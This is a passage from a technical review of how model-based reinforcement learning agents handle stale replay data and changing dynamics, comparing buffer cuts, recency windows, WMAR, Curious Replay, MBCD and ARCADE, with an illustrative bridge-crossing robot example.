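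- It reset the part of the world model that predicts the next compressed state, along with the outputs that depend on it. The policy and the encoder, which turns observations into compressed states, stayed as they were.

The table gives the mean return over three runs.

| Change | Frames after the change | Full buffer | Buffer cut | Dynamics model restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
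| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor gain halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motor gain halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

With the full buffer, the walker did not recover, and more than 60 percent of its stored transitions were still stale at the end of the run. The 10,000 transitions left after the cut were also stale, but 5,000 new transitions replaced half of them and 10,000 replaced them all.

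The restarted model had low returns in the first 30,000 frames because it first had to relearn how the body moves, but it then nearly caught up. With halved motor gain, the cut buffer later led by 56, 23 and 2 points in the three runs, so Yang claims only a faster recovery. Yang's explanation is that the encoder remains valid because the change alters how states evolve but not how they appear to the robot.

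Yang does not make clear whether the restarted model also trained on the shortened buffer. Yang presents the comparison as discarding the model versus discarding the data, but also states that the two responses differ only in whether the learned dynamics are discarded. If the restarted model had the full buffer, then a fresh network recovered on mostly stale data, and the old network's failure to recover would be partly due to the network itself.

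The three runs also start from the same saved agent and differ only in later chance events, so the spread between them does not show how another trained walker would respond. In these runs, Yang cut the buffer at the true moment of the change. When Yang instead let the loss-based detector trigger the cut after gravity doubled, the lead over the full buffer in the later period was 203 points, the same as with known timing. The detector's delay of at most 1,000 frames makes little difference when the agent would otherwise perform badly for 90,000.

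Forgetting hurt performance after a milder change. When gravity rose by 50%, the walker with the full buffer recovered to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one with the cut buffer levelled off at about 716.

### When age indicates staleness

Yang and colleagues compare full replay with a recency window that allows training only on the newest 10,000 transitions. The window is in force from 40,000 frames before the change. They express how well age separates stale data from fresh by the age-staleness AUC:

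$$\Pr[\text{age}(x_{\text{stale}}) > \text{age}(x_{\text{fresh}})] + \tfrac12 \Pr[\text{age}(x_{\text{stale}}) = \text{age}(x_{\text{fresh}})].$$

Here $x_{\text{stale}}$ and $x_{\text{fresh}}$ are a stale and a fresh transition drawn at random from the buffer. A value of 1 means that every stale transition is older than every fresh one, and 0.5 means that age predicts staleness no better than chance.

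Just after the bridge weakens, the AUC is 1, because every valid crossing is newer than all 200 stale ones. Suppose the robot makes 20 crossings of the weakened bridge, somebody repairs it, and the robot makes ten more. The 200 oldest crossings are now valid again, and the 20 in the middle are stale. Only ten of the 210 valid crossings are newer than the stale ones, so the AUC is $10/210$, or about 0.05. A window of the newest 30 crossings would keep all 20 stale ones and drop 200 valid ones.

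The next table gives the walker's mean return over the 90,000 frames after the change, for five random seeds. The last column is the window's advantage over full replay, with its standard error.

| Change | Age-staleness AUC | Full replay | Recency window | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor gain halved permanently | 1.00 | 177 | 323 | +146 ± 38 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 1.00 | 232 | 404 | +172 ± 42 |
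| Gain alternates every 20,000 frames | 0.54 | 481 | 290 | −191 ± 17 |
| No change | – | 936 | 735 | −201 ± 25 |

The last row shows how much a small buffer hurts performance when the dynamics have not changed. The same effect may explain the result for the milder gravity change, where the cut buffer plateaus at 716, close to the window's 735 in that row. Most of the harm after a mild change may come from keeping the buffer small afterwards rather than from discarding old data once.

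The AUC of 0.54 under alternation is an average over two opposite cases. For a buffer as long as the one in Yang's experiments, the AUC is close to 0.9 or higher whenever the gain is halved and close to 0.1 or lower whenever the original dynamics are back. Age separates stale from current data well at almost every moment, but at each switch the stale data go from being the oldest to being among the newest, or back. A learner that recognised the current regime could make good use of this pattern, but a fixed window cannot.

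The window's length made alternation especially damaging. Each action lasts two frames, so 10,000 transitions cover 20,000 frames, the length of one regime. At every switch after the first, the window therefore held only data from the regime that had just ended. When the original dynamics first returned, about nine-tenths of the full buffer matched them. Doubling the window reduced its disadvantage at every switching rate Yang and colleagues tested.

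They also varied how often the dynamics returned, with the same halving of the gain. As switching became more frequent, the average AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.53 and the window's advantage fell from +146 to −287. At an AUC of 0.87, the advantage was −19 ± 14, too close to zero to tell whether the window helped or hurt. More frequent switching also leaves less time to learn each regime, so the trend does not isolate the effect of the AUC.

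In tests with permanent changes of different sizes, the window did worse than full replay when the gain fell to 0.9 or 0.7 of its original value. It did 154 points worse at 0.6 but 68 points better at 0.5. The theory of the best weight on old data also predicts a threshold, though not at this value. At 0.3, the walker hardly moved under any rule.

The advantage of 68 at half gain comes from a separately trained set of walkers. In the original set, the same change gave an advantage of 146, so the size of the benefit evidently depends a good deal on the agent's earlier training.

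The window's disadvantage under alternation carried over to other settings more reliably than its advantage after permanent damage. On a simulated running body, the window scored 184 points more than full replay after damage and 126 points less under alternation. With the window, TD-MPC2, a different model-based algorithm, lost 123 points under alternation but gained only 8 ± 15 after damage. Its return with full replay was still near 800 after the damage, so there was little to recover. In two tests from an established benchmark, the window lost 222 points when joint damping varied cyclically and gained 94 ± 58 when friction drifted downwards, though this gain could be due to chance.

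### Small, random, reset or mixed

A window of 10,000 transitions is both newer and smaller than the full buffer. Yang and colleagues tested four other rules on the walker to separate the effects of recency and size. The table shows each rule's advantage over full replay in the same set of walkers.

| Walkers | Rule | Gain halved permanently | Gain alternates | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | Recency window | +146 | −191 | −201 |
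| Original set | Graded by prediction error | −14 | −17 | 0 |
| Original set | WMAR mixture | +210 | +3 | −120 |
| Second set | Recency window | +68 | −200 | not run |
| Second set | Random 10,000 | −92 | −238 | not run |
| Second set | Single reset | +205 | −175 | not run |

The random buffer holds a uniform sample of everything the agent has experienced. It has about the same share of stale data as the full buffer, so it has the same bias but less data to average out noise. It did worse than full replay in both conditions, which shows that the window's benefit came from recent data and not from a smaller buffer.

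The single reset empties the buffer at the first change and then lets it grow. After a permanent change it clearly beat the window, probably because the buffer could grow freely both before the change and after the reset. Yang's experiment gave a similar result. After the same halving of the gain, a cut made at the change gave an average return of 404 over the 90,000 frames, compared with 323 and 288 for the windows already in use before the change. But the saved agents differed, so the comparison is only rough.

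When the dynamics alternated, the reset lost 175 points and did worse than full replay for all five seeds. Discarding the data once caused most of the loss, because the agent had no data from the original dynamics when they returned.

Replay graded by prediction error gives less weight to transitions that the current model predicts badly. The aim was to identify stale data, but the weighting made almost no difference. This is probably because the model has learned the old dynamics, so just after a change it predicts stale transitions well and fresh ones badly. At the bridge, the model still predicts that most crossings will succeed, so this weighting would reduce the influence of the failures, which are the evidence of damage.

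### Keeping a sample of everything

*Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Luke Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo, 2024) presents WMAR (World Models with Augmented Replay), which was designed to stop a learner from forgetting earlier tasks. WMAR splits DreamerV3's replay buffer into two halves of about 262,000 observations each. One half holds the newest experience, and the other holds a random sample of the whole history in chunks of 512 steps. To choose the sample, WMAR gives each chunk a random number when it arrives, and this half keeps the chunks with the highest numbers, so every chunk has the same chance of being kept, whatever its age. Training draws evenly on both halves.

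The agent trained on four Atari games in turn. By the end, the first game still made up a quarter of the random half of the training data, or an eighth of the total. On a scale where, for each game, 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an agent trained only on that game, WMAR had lost an average of 0.07. DreamerV3 with the same memory had lost 0.67. But WMAR was slower to learn new games. Its average score while learning a game was 39 percent below that of an agent trained only on that game, whereas DreamerV3's was 105 percent above. On variants of the platform game CoinRun with the same mechanics but different graphics, neither agent forgot on average.

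*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026), a later version by an overlapping team, also tested games that come back, by training on six Atari games in two rounds. Between its first and second encounter with a game, ARROW lost about a tenth as much performance as DreamerV3. Giving a quarter, half or three-quarters of the memory to the random sample changed the results only about as much as changing the random seed.

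These results transfer only partly to a change in dynamics. The screen shows which game is running, so data from Boxing do not contradict data from Seaquest. But a walker with weak motors may be in the same position as one with strong motors, and the same command will then have a different result.

The WMAR mixture's return of 387 on the walker after a permanent change is therefore surprisingly high. The recency window's return was 323, though the difference is not large for five seeds. A mixture of half stale and half fresh data would be a poor choice for a table of counts, because it would give an estimate of 0.7 at the bridge and the robot would keep crossing. But DreamerV3 carries a summary of recent steps from one prediction to the next. Given enough fresh data, it could learn to recognise weak motors from how the body has just moved and make different predictions for each regime. The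 mixture may have helped by raising the share of fresh data enough for this, but Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

After damage, the mixture gained 111 points on the running body, less than the window's 184. But under alternation it lost 42 points, while the window lost 126. When nothing changed, the walker lost 120 points with the mixture.

### Replaying what the model predicts badly

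Three years earlier, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, had taken the opposite approach to error-graded replay. They kept all the data but trained more often on transitions that the model had rarely seen or predicted badly. The chance of drawing transition $i$ is proportional to

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal L_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha},$$

where $v_i$ is the number of times the agent has already trained on the transition and $\mathcal L_i$ is the world model's loss on it. With their settings of $c = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the first term falls below 1 after about 26 replays. The second term, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, then decides how often the transition returns.

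Curious Replay was designed to keep world models from neglecting new data. In one test, an agent driven only by curiosity explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. With uniform replay, the agent saw the ball for tens of thousands of steps without learning to model it, and took ten times longer to interact with it than when the ball was there from the start. With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball more than six times sooner than with uniform replay.

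Curious Replay also helped in tasks with rewards. After 500,000 steps in three control tasks, Kauvar and colleagues removed limits on how the body could move. By step 750,000, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it. On Crafter, a survival game in which each new tool makes further achievements possible, DreamerV3 scored 19.4 percent with Curious Replay and 14.5 percent without it. On 20 control tasks that did not change, DreamerV3's average score was almost the same with and without it.

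Curious Replay also avoided the forgetting that comes with clearing the buffer. After the researchers removed the ball again, the model could still predict scenes with the ball, but an agent whose buffer they cleared at that point largely lost this ability. In another test, where the background image changed and later changed back, Curious Replay helped after the first change and did no harm after the second.

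In most of these tests, the old data were incomplete but still correct. For example, adding a ball does not change how the agent moves through empty space. When the dynamics themselves change, new transitions have the highest loss only until the model fits them. After that, the outdated transitions have the highest loss, so the second term brings them back into training.

Random outcomes cause a separate problem. If a robot at a sound bridge sampled crossings by the loss term alone, it would replay failures too often, and its estimate of $p$ would settle at about 0.75 instead of 0.9. The published algorithm does not correct for this. Kauvar and colleagues found no harm from a randomly changing background, but the policy does not need to predict the background.

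Later work has simplified or extended the idea. *Simulus* (2025) draws a fixed share of each batch according to the model's loss and the rest uniformly, so that no transition is neglected for long. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) combines reconstruction error, value error and return into one priority, and reports a consistently lower dynamics loss. Both methods are meant to speed up learning in general, so their results are weak evidence about how to treat stale data.

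### Related results from other groups

Neither Brown study appears to have an independent replication yet, but two other groups have studied replay after sudden changes. In a Georgia Institute of Technology dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) points out that Dreamer uses each batch first to fit the world model and then to supply starting states for the imagined trajectories that train the policy. The most useful data for one purpose may not suit the other. Balloch therefore gives each transition a separate priority for each purpose, and reports better adaptation than with Dreamer or Curious Replay in grid puzzles and for a walker whose thighs changed length.

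Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, studied soft actor-critic, which has no transition model. Their method, DEER, detects a change by training a classifier to tell the latest rewards from slightly earlier ones. It then gives each transition from before the change the priority

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{|Q_{\text{new}}-Q_{\text{old}}|}},$$

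where $Q_{\text{old}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ are the estimated returns of its action before and after. After the bridge weakens, crossing is worth 3.2 minutes less, so an old crossing gets a priority of 0.08. An old detour trip keeps a priority of 1. This separates the two routes without a map of neighbourhoods. But a one-minute toll would cut the priority of old crossings to 0.54, although they remain accurate evidence about the dynamics.

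Duan and colleagues changed friction and joint damping for a running body and compared five replay methods over the next 100,000 steps. With no change, all five had returns between 11,754 and 11,975. With the largest change, returns ranged from 5,204 for replay prioritised by the error in the value estimate to 9,856 for DEER. They explain that once the values fit the new environment, data from the old one have the largest errors. Prioritising by a world model's loss would have the same problem. The results support the Brown finding that the choice of data matters more after larger changes, though only for a learner without a model.

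In these experiments, the dynamics changed for the whole body at once, so old transitions became unreliable almost everywhere. If the dynamics changed in only one place, the replay buffer of Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues would keep valid data that a window, a cut or a reset throws away.

### From detecting a change to deciding what to keep

A real robot has no labels for stale data. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether its own movements contain enough information to choose between full replay and the recency window. For each joint in each episode, they compute the actuator response

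$$K = \frac{\sum_t a_t\,\Delta v_t}{\epsilon + \sum_t a_t^2},$$

where $a_t$ is the command to the joint's motor at step $t$, $\Delta v_t$ is the change in the joint's velocity over that step and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the average change in velocity per unit of command, so it should fall when a motor weakens. It also varies with the robot's gait and its contact with the ground. The choice then takes four steps:

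1. An algorithm divides the series of episodes into segments with roughly constant response, each at least five episodes long.
2. It labels an earlier segment as stale if its response differs from that of the final segment by more than three standard errors.
3. From these labels it computes the age-staleness AUC. It estimates the size of the change as one minus the ratio of the fresh median response to the stale one.
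4. It chooses the recency window if the AUC is at least 0.87 and the size at least 0.40. Otherwise it keeps everything.

When the gain fell permanently to half, the method found the change in all five runs and placed it one episode late. This is an error in dating the change, not a detection delay, because the method works on the finished record. It could not have recognised the new regime until at least five episodes had passed, since a segment must last that long.

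The window was the better strategy in all five runs, but it was chosen in only three. In one of the other two, the estimated AUC (0.72) and the estimated size (0.36) were both too low. In the other, the estimated size was high enough at 0.43, but the estimated AUC was 0.47, when the true AUC was 1.

Across 24 recorded runs, which also included milder and alternating changes, the method chose the better strategy 19 times. A rule that never discards data would have matched that score if full replay was the better strategy in all 19 runs outside this group of five, as the average returns suggest. Yang and colleagues add that some correct choices under alternation came about because the method underestimated the size of the change, not because it recognised the alternation. They also set the thresholds using results from the same walker.

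Detecting a change is easier than deciding which data to keep. Detection only requires evidence that two stretches of data differ, and halving the motor response makes a large difference. Deciding which data to keep requires a label for every earlier segment and an accurate estimate of the size of the change. The estimates averaged 0.43 when the gain had fallen by 0.5 and 0.35 when it had fallen by 0.4. The best choice reverses between those two cases, and the return from discarding old data differs by more than 200 points, but the average estimates differ by only 0.08 and lie close to the threshold, one on each side.

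During the first 20,000 frames after the gain falls, a permanent change and an alternating one produce the same data, so even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. The AUC is 1 and the size is 0.5 in both cases, but the window gains 146 points if the change is permanent and loses 191 if it alternates. With these figures, discarding old data helps on average only if the probability that the change is permanent exceeds 57 percent. The robot would have to estimate that probability from knowledge of its motors or from past changes.

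A mixture could make the forecast less important. On the walker, WMAR beat full replay by 210 points after the permanent change and matched it when the dynamics alternated. Its main disadvantage appeared when nothing had changed, and an agent could avoid that by switching to the mixture only after an alarm. Neither Brown study tested this.

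## Storing several models in case old dynamics return

Suppose the bridge weakens every winter and somebody repairs it every spring. The robot could keep a separate model for each regime and switch between them. If it deleted its winter data in spring, it would have to collect them again the next year, and if it kept one record for everything, it would mix the two seasons. In the second winter, the robot would already have a winter model with $p = 0.5$, so it could run a plain CUSUM for a drop to that value. After about 14 crossings it would switch to last winter's model and take the detour, without having to estimate $p$ from those crossings.

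The idea goes back to *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006), which describes RL-CD (reinforcement learning with context detection). RL-CD keeps several partial models and scores each by how well it predicts. The learner uses the best-scoring model and builds a new one when none predicts well, so nobody has to specify the number of regimes in advance.

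Setting the threshold for accepting a stored model is hard. Suppose the score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the outcomes. The winter model gives success and failure equal probability, so it scores $-0.69$ per crossing whatever happens. If the bridge collapsed and every crossing failed, its score would not change, so a threshold that accepted it in an ordinary winter would still accept it, and the robot would not build a new model.

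Alegre and colleagues point out that RL-CD works only with discrete states and actions. A later version by Emmanuel Hadoux and colleagues, which detects changes with a CUSUM-based test, also requires discrete states.

### A model, a buffer and a policy for each regime

MBCD (Model-Based RL Context Detection), by Alegre and colleagues, extends the approach to continuous states and actions. For every regime it stores an ensemble of five neural networks, a buffer of real transitions and a policy. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every component of the next state and for the reward, and MBCD combines the five predictions into one normal distribution. At each step, the learner does the following:

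1. It acts with the policy of the present regime and observes the next state and the reward.
2. It updates one running sum for each stored regime and one for an unseen regime.
3. If any sum exceeds the threshold $h$, it switches to the regime with the largest sum and resets all the sums. If that regime is the unseen one, it creates a new ensemble and an empty buffer, and copies the previous policy as a starting point.
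4. It adds the transition to the buffer of the regime it now considers present.

Every 250 steps, the learner trains the current regime's ensemble on that regime's buffer. It then simulates 100,000 one-step transitions from stored states and trains the policy with soft actor-critic on both real and simulated transitions. After a switch, it discards the previous regime's simulated transitions.

For a stored regime $k$, the sum is a CUSUM against the present regime $z$:

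$$W_{k,t} = \max\left(0,\; W_{k,t-1} + \log\frac{p_k(y_t \mid x_t)}{p_z(y_t \mid x_t)}\right),$$

where $x_t$ is the state and action, and $y_t$ is the next state and reward. An unseen regime has no model to put in the numerator. MBCD uses a normal distribution with the present model's variances, centred $\delta$ standard deviations away from what the learner has just observed. With $d$ components in $y_t$, and $e_i$ as the error in component $i$ divided by its predicted standard deviation, each step then adds

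$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} e_i^2 - d\,\delta^2\right).$$

The sum for an unseen regime therefore rises only when the errors are typically more than $\delta$ times as large as the model predicts. In the main experiments, $\delta$ was 2, $h$ was 100 and $d$ was 18. An accurate model lowers the sum by 27 per step on average. If a change makes the errors three times as large as predicted, the sum rises by 45 per step and passes the threshold $h$ at the third step. If the errors are less than twice as large as predicted, the sum tends to fall and the learner never creates a new regime, even if the change greatly reduces reward.

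Because $y_t$ includes the reward, MBCD also creates a new regime when only the reward changes. A toll on the bridge, for example, could make MBCD start an empty buffer and stop using the robot's earlier crossings, even though they still describe the dynamics correctly.

### What the optimality claim assumes

Alegre and colleagues claim that MBCD detects changes with the minimum expected delay while limiting the false-alarm rate. This claim relies on CUSUM theory, which assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known, and holds only as the false-alarm rate approaches zero. MBCD has to learn these distributions, so it starts testing in each new regime only after a warm-up, which ends when the ensemble's members agree well enough. As the earlier bridge example showed, agreement within an ensemble does not guarantee accuracy.

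Alegre and colleagues cite a proof by John Healy that covers several variables at once, for a shift in the mean of a normal distribution. The proof does not carry over directly to the sum for an unseen regime, because the theory compares two fixed distributions and the alternative in that sum changes with every observation. This matters little for chance alarms, since an accurate model would almost never trigger one with $h$ at 100. Most false alarms must therefore come from errors in the model.

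To get from a short delay to low regret, Alegre and colleagues must also assume that the old and new policies lead to nearly the same states during the delay, so that the learner loses only the difference in reward over those few steps. This assumption fits a robot that slows down when a motor fails, but not one that falls over. They also compare the learner with one that already has the best policy for the new regime at the change point. That comparison is reasonable when a regime returns, but in an unfamiliar regime, learning the policy takes far longer than detecting the change.

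A threshold of 100 is practical for a simulated robot because each step provides 18 numbers. At the bridge, each crossing adds 0.511 on average, so with this threshold the alarm would take about 196 crossings instead of 14.

### How MBCD did when regimes returned

Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and in a two-dimensional maze. In HalfCheetah, the changes were a headwind, a joint that was disabled or had its torque reversed, and different target speeds. In the maze, the walls or the goal moved. The baselines were soft actor-critic and MBPO, which uses the same kind of model and policy as MBCD but only one of each. Alegre and colleagues plot the returns, averaged over 7 or 20 random seeds.

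MBCD did no better than MBPO the first time each regime appeared, because it had to train a new model while MBPO had to correct an old one. MBCD did better from about step 160,000, when earlier regimes recurred. It identified them within a few steps and its return was close to the best possible straight away, while MBPO had to adapt again. Soft actor-critic never reached a reasonable return in any regime.

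In a harder test after initial training, the regime changed every 25 steps. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an oracle that had the best policy for every regime and switched without delay.

MBCD never created a regime for the wind and kept using the default model. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind hardly affected the transitions, so one policy worked well in both conditions. That was harmless here, but MBCD creates regimes based only on prediction error, so it would also create one for a large change in a variable that does not matter for the task.

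### Errors that stay in the library

A false alarm is worse for a learner with a library than for one that only restarts, because it can create a duplicate model. Suppose one makes the robot open a second record for the sound bridge, and 16 of the next 20 crossings succeed. The new model estimates $p$ as 0.8, while the original has 0.9. If both estimates stayed fixed, a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.91 would need about 188 crossings to return to the original. But the new model keeps learning, so the two become harder to tell apart and the robot may never switch back. From then on it may divide its data between two records of the same bridge. MBCD has no step for merging regimes, but a learner could add one by periodically checking whether a single model fits both buffers as well as two models do.

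The detection delay also puts data under the wrong regime. MBCD adds each transition to the regime it estimates to be active at the time and does not move it later. Each winter, the 14 crossings before the alarm would go into the record of the sound bridge. If that record gains 200 sound crossings a year, its estimate settles at 0.87 instead of 0.9. With the same delay but only 20 sound crossings a year, it settles at 0.74. On the running body, a delay of three steps would misfile 12 percent of the data when regimes last 25 steps.

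This error is easy to reduce. The last time the winning sum was zero is a standard estimate of the change point. When the alarm goes off, the learner could move all transitions since then into the other buffer. A new regime would benefit most, because its buffer is otherwise empty.

As the library grows, the learner has to evaluate more networks at each step (50 for ten regimes) and has more chances to switch wrongly. To keep the overall false-alarm rate the same with ten alternatives, the learner can raise the threshold by $\log 10$, or 2.3, which adds four or five crossings to the delay at the bridge.

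The library grows faster when changes are local. If each of ten bridges can weaken independently, the map has 1,024 possible regimes, and MBCD would need a complete model for each combination it met. Storing two models for each bridge would require only 20 models. For such changes, a library should store parts of the environment separately, as the methods with separate histories do.

A new winter may also differ from the last. Suppose this year $p$ falls only to 0.7, where the bridge is still the better route. A robot that knows only 0.9 and 0.5 finds the winter model slightly more probable, and after about 97 crossings it switches to the detour. It then stops crossing the bridge, so it gets no new data from which to learn that both models were wrong.

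The calendar would help predict when the bridge will fail, but MBCD cannot use it. Alegre and colleagues assume that each new regime is drawn independently from an unknown distribution, so MBCD cannot predict a failure that happens every December any better than one that happens at random. A robot that knew the pattern could also schedule its test crossings for spring, when a repair is likely.

### Adapting one model from the last few steps

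A learner can train one model that adapts to the current regime instead of choosing among stored models. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) does this with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly from a little new data.

During training, the learner takes a stretch of recorded experience from one of many environments. It adapts the model to the first $M$ steps and measures the error on the next $K$. It then changes the starting parameters $\theta$ to make this error smaller. In GrBAL, the gradient-based version, the adaptation is a gradient step:

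$$\theta' = \theta + \psi\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1}\log p_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m,a_m),$$

where training can also set the step size $\psi$. ReBAL uses a recurrent network instead, which adapts by updating its internal state. In use, GrBAL plans with $\theta'$, takes one action, returns to $\theta$ and adapts again from the latest $M$ steps. It therefore needs no alarm and has no regimes to confuse. It assumes only that the dynamics stay the same over each short stretch.

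The bridge model has one parameter, $p$, and the gradient step moves it from its starting value by a fixed fraction of the difference between that value and the recent success rate. Suppose training has set the starting value to 0.7 and the fraction to 70 percent. After five successes in ten crossings, the estimate is 0.56 and the robot takes the detour. If the true value of $p$ were 0.7, the estimate would average 0.7 and the robot would usually keep crossing, which is the correct choice, whereas the library of two models led to the wrong one.

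The short memory is a weakness. After ten detours, the last ten trips include no crossings, so the estimate returns to 0.7 and the robot tries the bridge again, however often it has failed there before. The estimate is also noisy. When $p$ is 0.5, there is a 38 percent chance that six or more of ten crossings succeed, in which case the robot keeps crossing.

Nagabandi and colleagues trained on the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience. In simulation, they disabled a joint of a running body or a leg of a four-legged robot partway through a run. They also made the running body cross blocks floating on water. GrBAL did better than an ordinary model, even when the ordinary model also took a gradient step at each time step, which shows that training for adaptation mattered. On the floating blocks and after the leg failure, GrBAL also beat a fixed model trained on unlimited data from the test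 environment.

GrBAL then learned to control a small six-legged robot from about 30 minutes of data on each of three surfaces. On these surfaces, it followed paths about as well as an ordinary model. When the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope or pulled a load, GrBAL kept it much closer to the path than the ordinary model did, although the training data contained none of these conditions.

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2019), a sequel by Nagabandi, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, uses a mixture of adapted models, so the learner can return to an earlier one. Alegre and colleagues object that both methods need training in advance and assume that later regimes come from the same distribution as those in training.

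Their own comparison supports the objection. Each method trained for 60,000 steps, with a different joint of the running body disabled every 100 steps. MBCD got higher returns than GrBAL and ReBAL, though its returns varied more. Part of this lead came from its trained policies, since MBCD did worse when it planned its actions as the other two do. After the researchers introduced unfamiliar regimes in the maze at step 3,000, MBCD recovered from a short dip, while the meta-learned models did poorly.

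### A context vector, and what happens outside the training range

GrBAL has to use the same parameters to identify the regime and predict the next state. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) separates the two tasks. One network, the context encoder, turns the last few actions and changes of state into a short vector. A second network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and this vector. A third uses the same vector to predict backwards, from the next state to the current one. Both predictions cover several future steps, which makes the vector more likely to capture lasting properties such as a body's mass.

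Separating the tasks seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues simply gave an ordinary model the recent transitions as extra inputs, its return on the running body fell from 1,561 to 1,301, even within the training range.

Training used a range of body masses, and testing used masses moderately or far outside that range. The table gives average returns over five runs. "Ensemble" is a set of networks that also predict their own noise.

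| Model | Running body: in range | Moderately outside | Far outside | Four-legged robot: in range | Moderately outside | Far outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,561 | 1,027 | 687 | 646 | 520 | 386 |
| GrBAL | 117 | −44 | −95 | 55 | 47 | 43 |
| ReBAL | 1,087 | 658 | 397 | 100 | 73 | 53 |
| Ensemble | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 | 1,183 | 1,075 | 857 |
| Ordinary with context | 3,537 | 1,556 | 1,265 | 1,851 | 1,316 | 821 |
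| Ensemble with context | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 | 2,848 | 2,121 | 1,201 |

Adding the context vector raised every return in the table. Lee and colleagues also say that it greatly reduces the gap between training and test environments, but the table only partly supports this. On the four-legged robot, with masses far outside the training range, the ensemble kept 72 percent of its in-range return without the context vector and 42 percent with it. The vector mostly improved the model at all masses, and the model still got worse as the masses moved further from the training range.

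In Lee and colleagues' tests, GrBAL did worse than a model that never adapts, the opposite of what Nagabandi and colleagues found. The tests differed in that Lee and colleagues drew the mass at the start of each episode and kept it fixed, so their results provide little evidence about recovery from a change mid-run. Still, *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) also reports that GrBAL and ReBAL did worse than the model-free methods PPO and soft actor-critic on comparable tasks with hardware faults.

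### Keeping the features and relearning the rest

Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, combine a representation learned in advance with an explicit test for change points. Their model predicts the next state from known physics plus a correction $\theta z$. A neural network computes the features $z$ from the state and action, and it stays fixed after training. During operation, the learner updates only the matrix $\theta$, by Bayesian linear regression. Its uncertainty about each row of $\theta$ is a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which changes at each step by

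$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = \gamma\,\Sigma_{k-1}^{-1} + \frac{z_k z_k^{\top}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 if the dynamics have not changed and $\beta^2$, which is less than 1, if they have. This is the power prior described earlier, applied at the moment of a suspected change. With $\beta = 0.1$, the robot's 200 old crossings would count as two. After 20 fresh crossings with ten successes, it would estimate $p$ as 0.54 and take the detour.

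The old data lose a fixed proportion of their weight, so more weight remains after a longer regime. After 20,000 old crossings, the old data would still count as 200 crossings, and the robot would again make 440 bad crossings unless it declared a second change point and reduced the weight further.

ARCADE stores several possible histories of when changes happened. At each step it splits every history into one with a change at that step and one without, keeps only the most probable histories, and averages their predictions. But the published scoring rule counts the latest observation twice, once in the probability of the observation and again in the probability of a change. If changes have a prior probability of 1 percent, an observation should have to be 99 times as probable under a change for the history with the change to score higher, but under the published rule a factor of 10 is enough.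 ARCADE therefore responds faster to changes but is more prone to false alarms from a single odd reading.

Yadav and colleagues prove that the learner's squared prediction error exceeds that of the best sequence of matrices chosen in hindsight by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time and linearly with the number of changes. The bound applies to prediction error, not return. Because the comparison uses the same fixed features, the bound does not limit the error from dynamics that those features cannot express. The proof also requires varied data within every regime and assumes that the learner never drops the true history from its list.

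In a simulation of a cart with a pole, the researchers pushed the cart and reduced both masses by 10 percent during each run. The cumulative prediction error was 5.8 with change-point detection, 10.3 without it and 24.0 without any updating. They then flew a real quadrotor in a figure of eight with a swinging load, which it dropped before the second lap. With a 175-gram load at 2.5 metres per second, the typical tracking error was 12.0 centimetres with change-point detection, 13.5 without it and 26.9 with a fixed model. Across the nine combinations of load and speed, change-point detection accounted for between a tenth and a third of the improvement over the fixed model. These averages cover whole flights, and the benefit was clearest just after the drop, when ARCADE settled fastest.

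The training flights carried loads of 10, 100 and 200 grams, so the test loads of 75, 125 and 175 grams were within the trained range. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed features may become unsuitable over a long deployment.

ARCADE keeps several histories, but it is not a library of models. Once the evidence for a change is strong, ARCADE discards the histories without that change and loses its full-strength belief about the old regime. If the old dynamics return, it has to relearn $\theta$. This is fast when $\theta$ is small, so a separate library may add little for a robot with good fixed features.

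Neither ARCADE's experiments nor Yang's show how much a library of models would help a deep world model. Yadav and colleagues did not include MBCD among their baselines, and their quadrotor never picked its load up again, so the earlier dynamics never returned. Yang tested a fresh dynamics model as an "MBCD-style" response, but only on the first encounter with each new regime, when a library would not yet have a model for it. Yang lists an explicit library as future work. The walker whose motor gain alternated every 20,000 frames would be a suitable test, because from the second cycle on, a library would have a model and a buffer for each regime.
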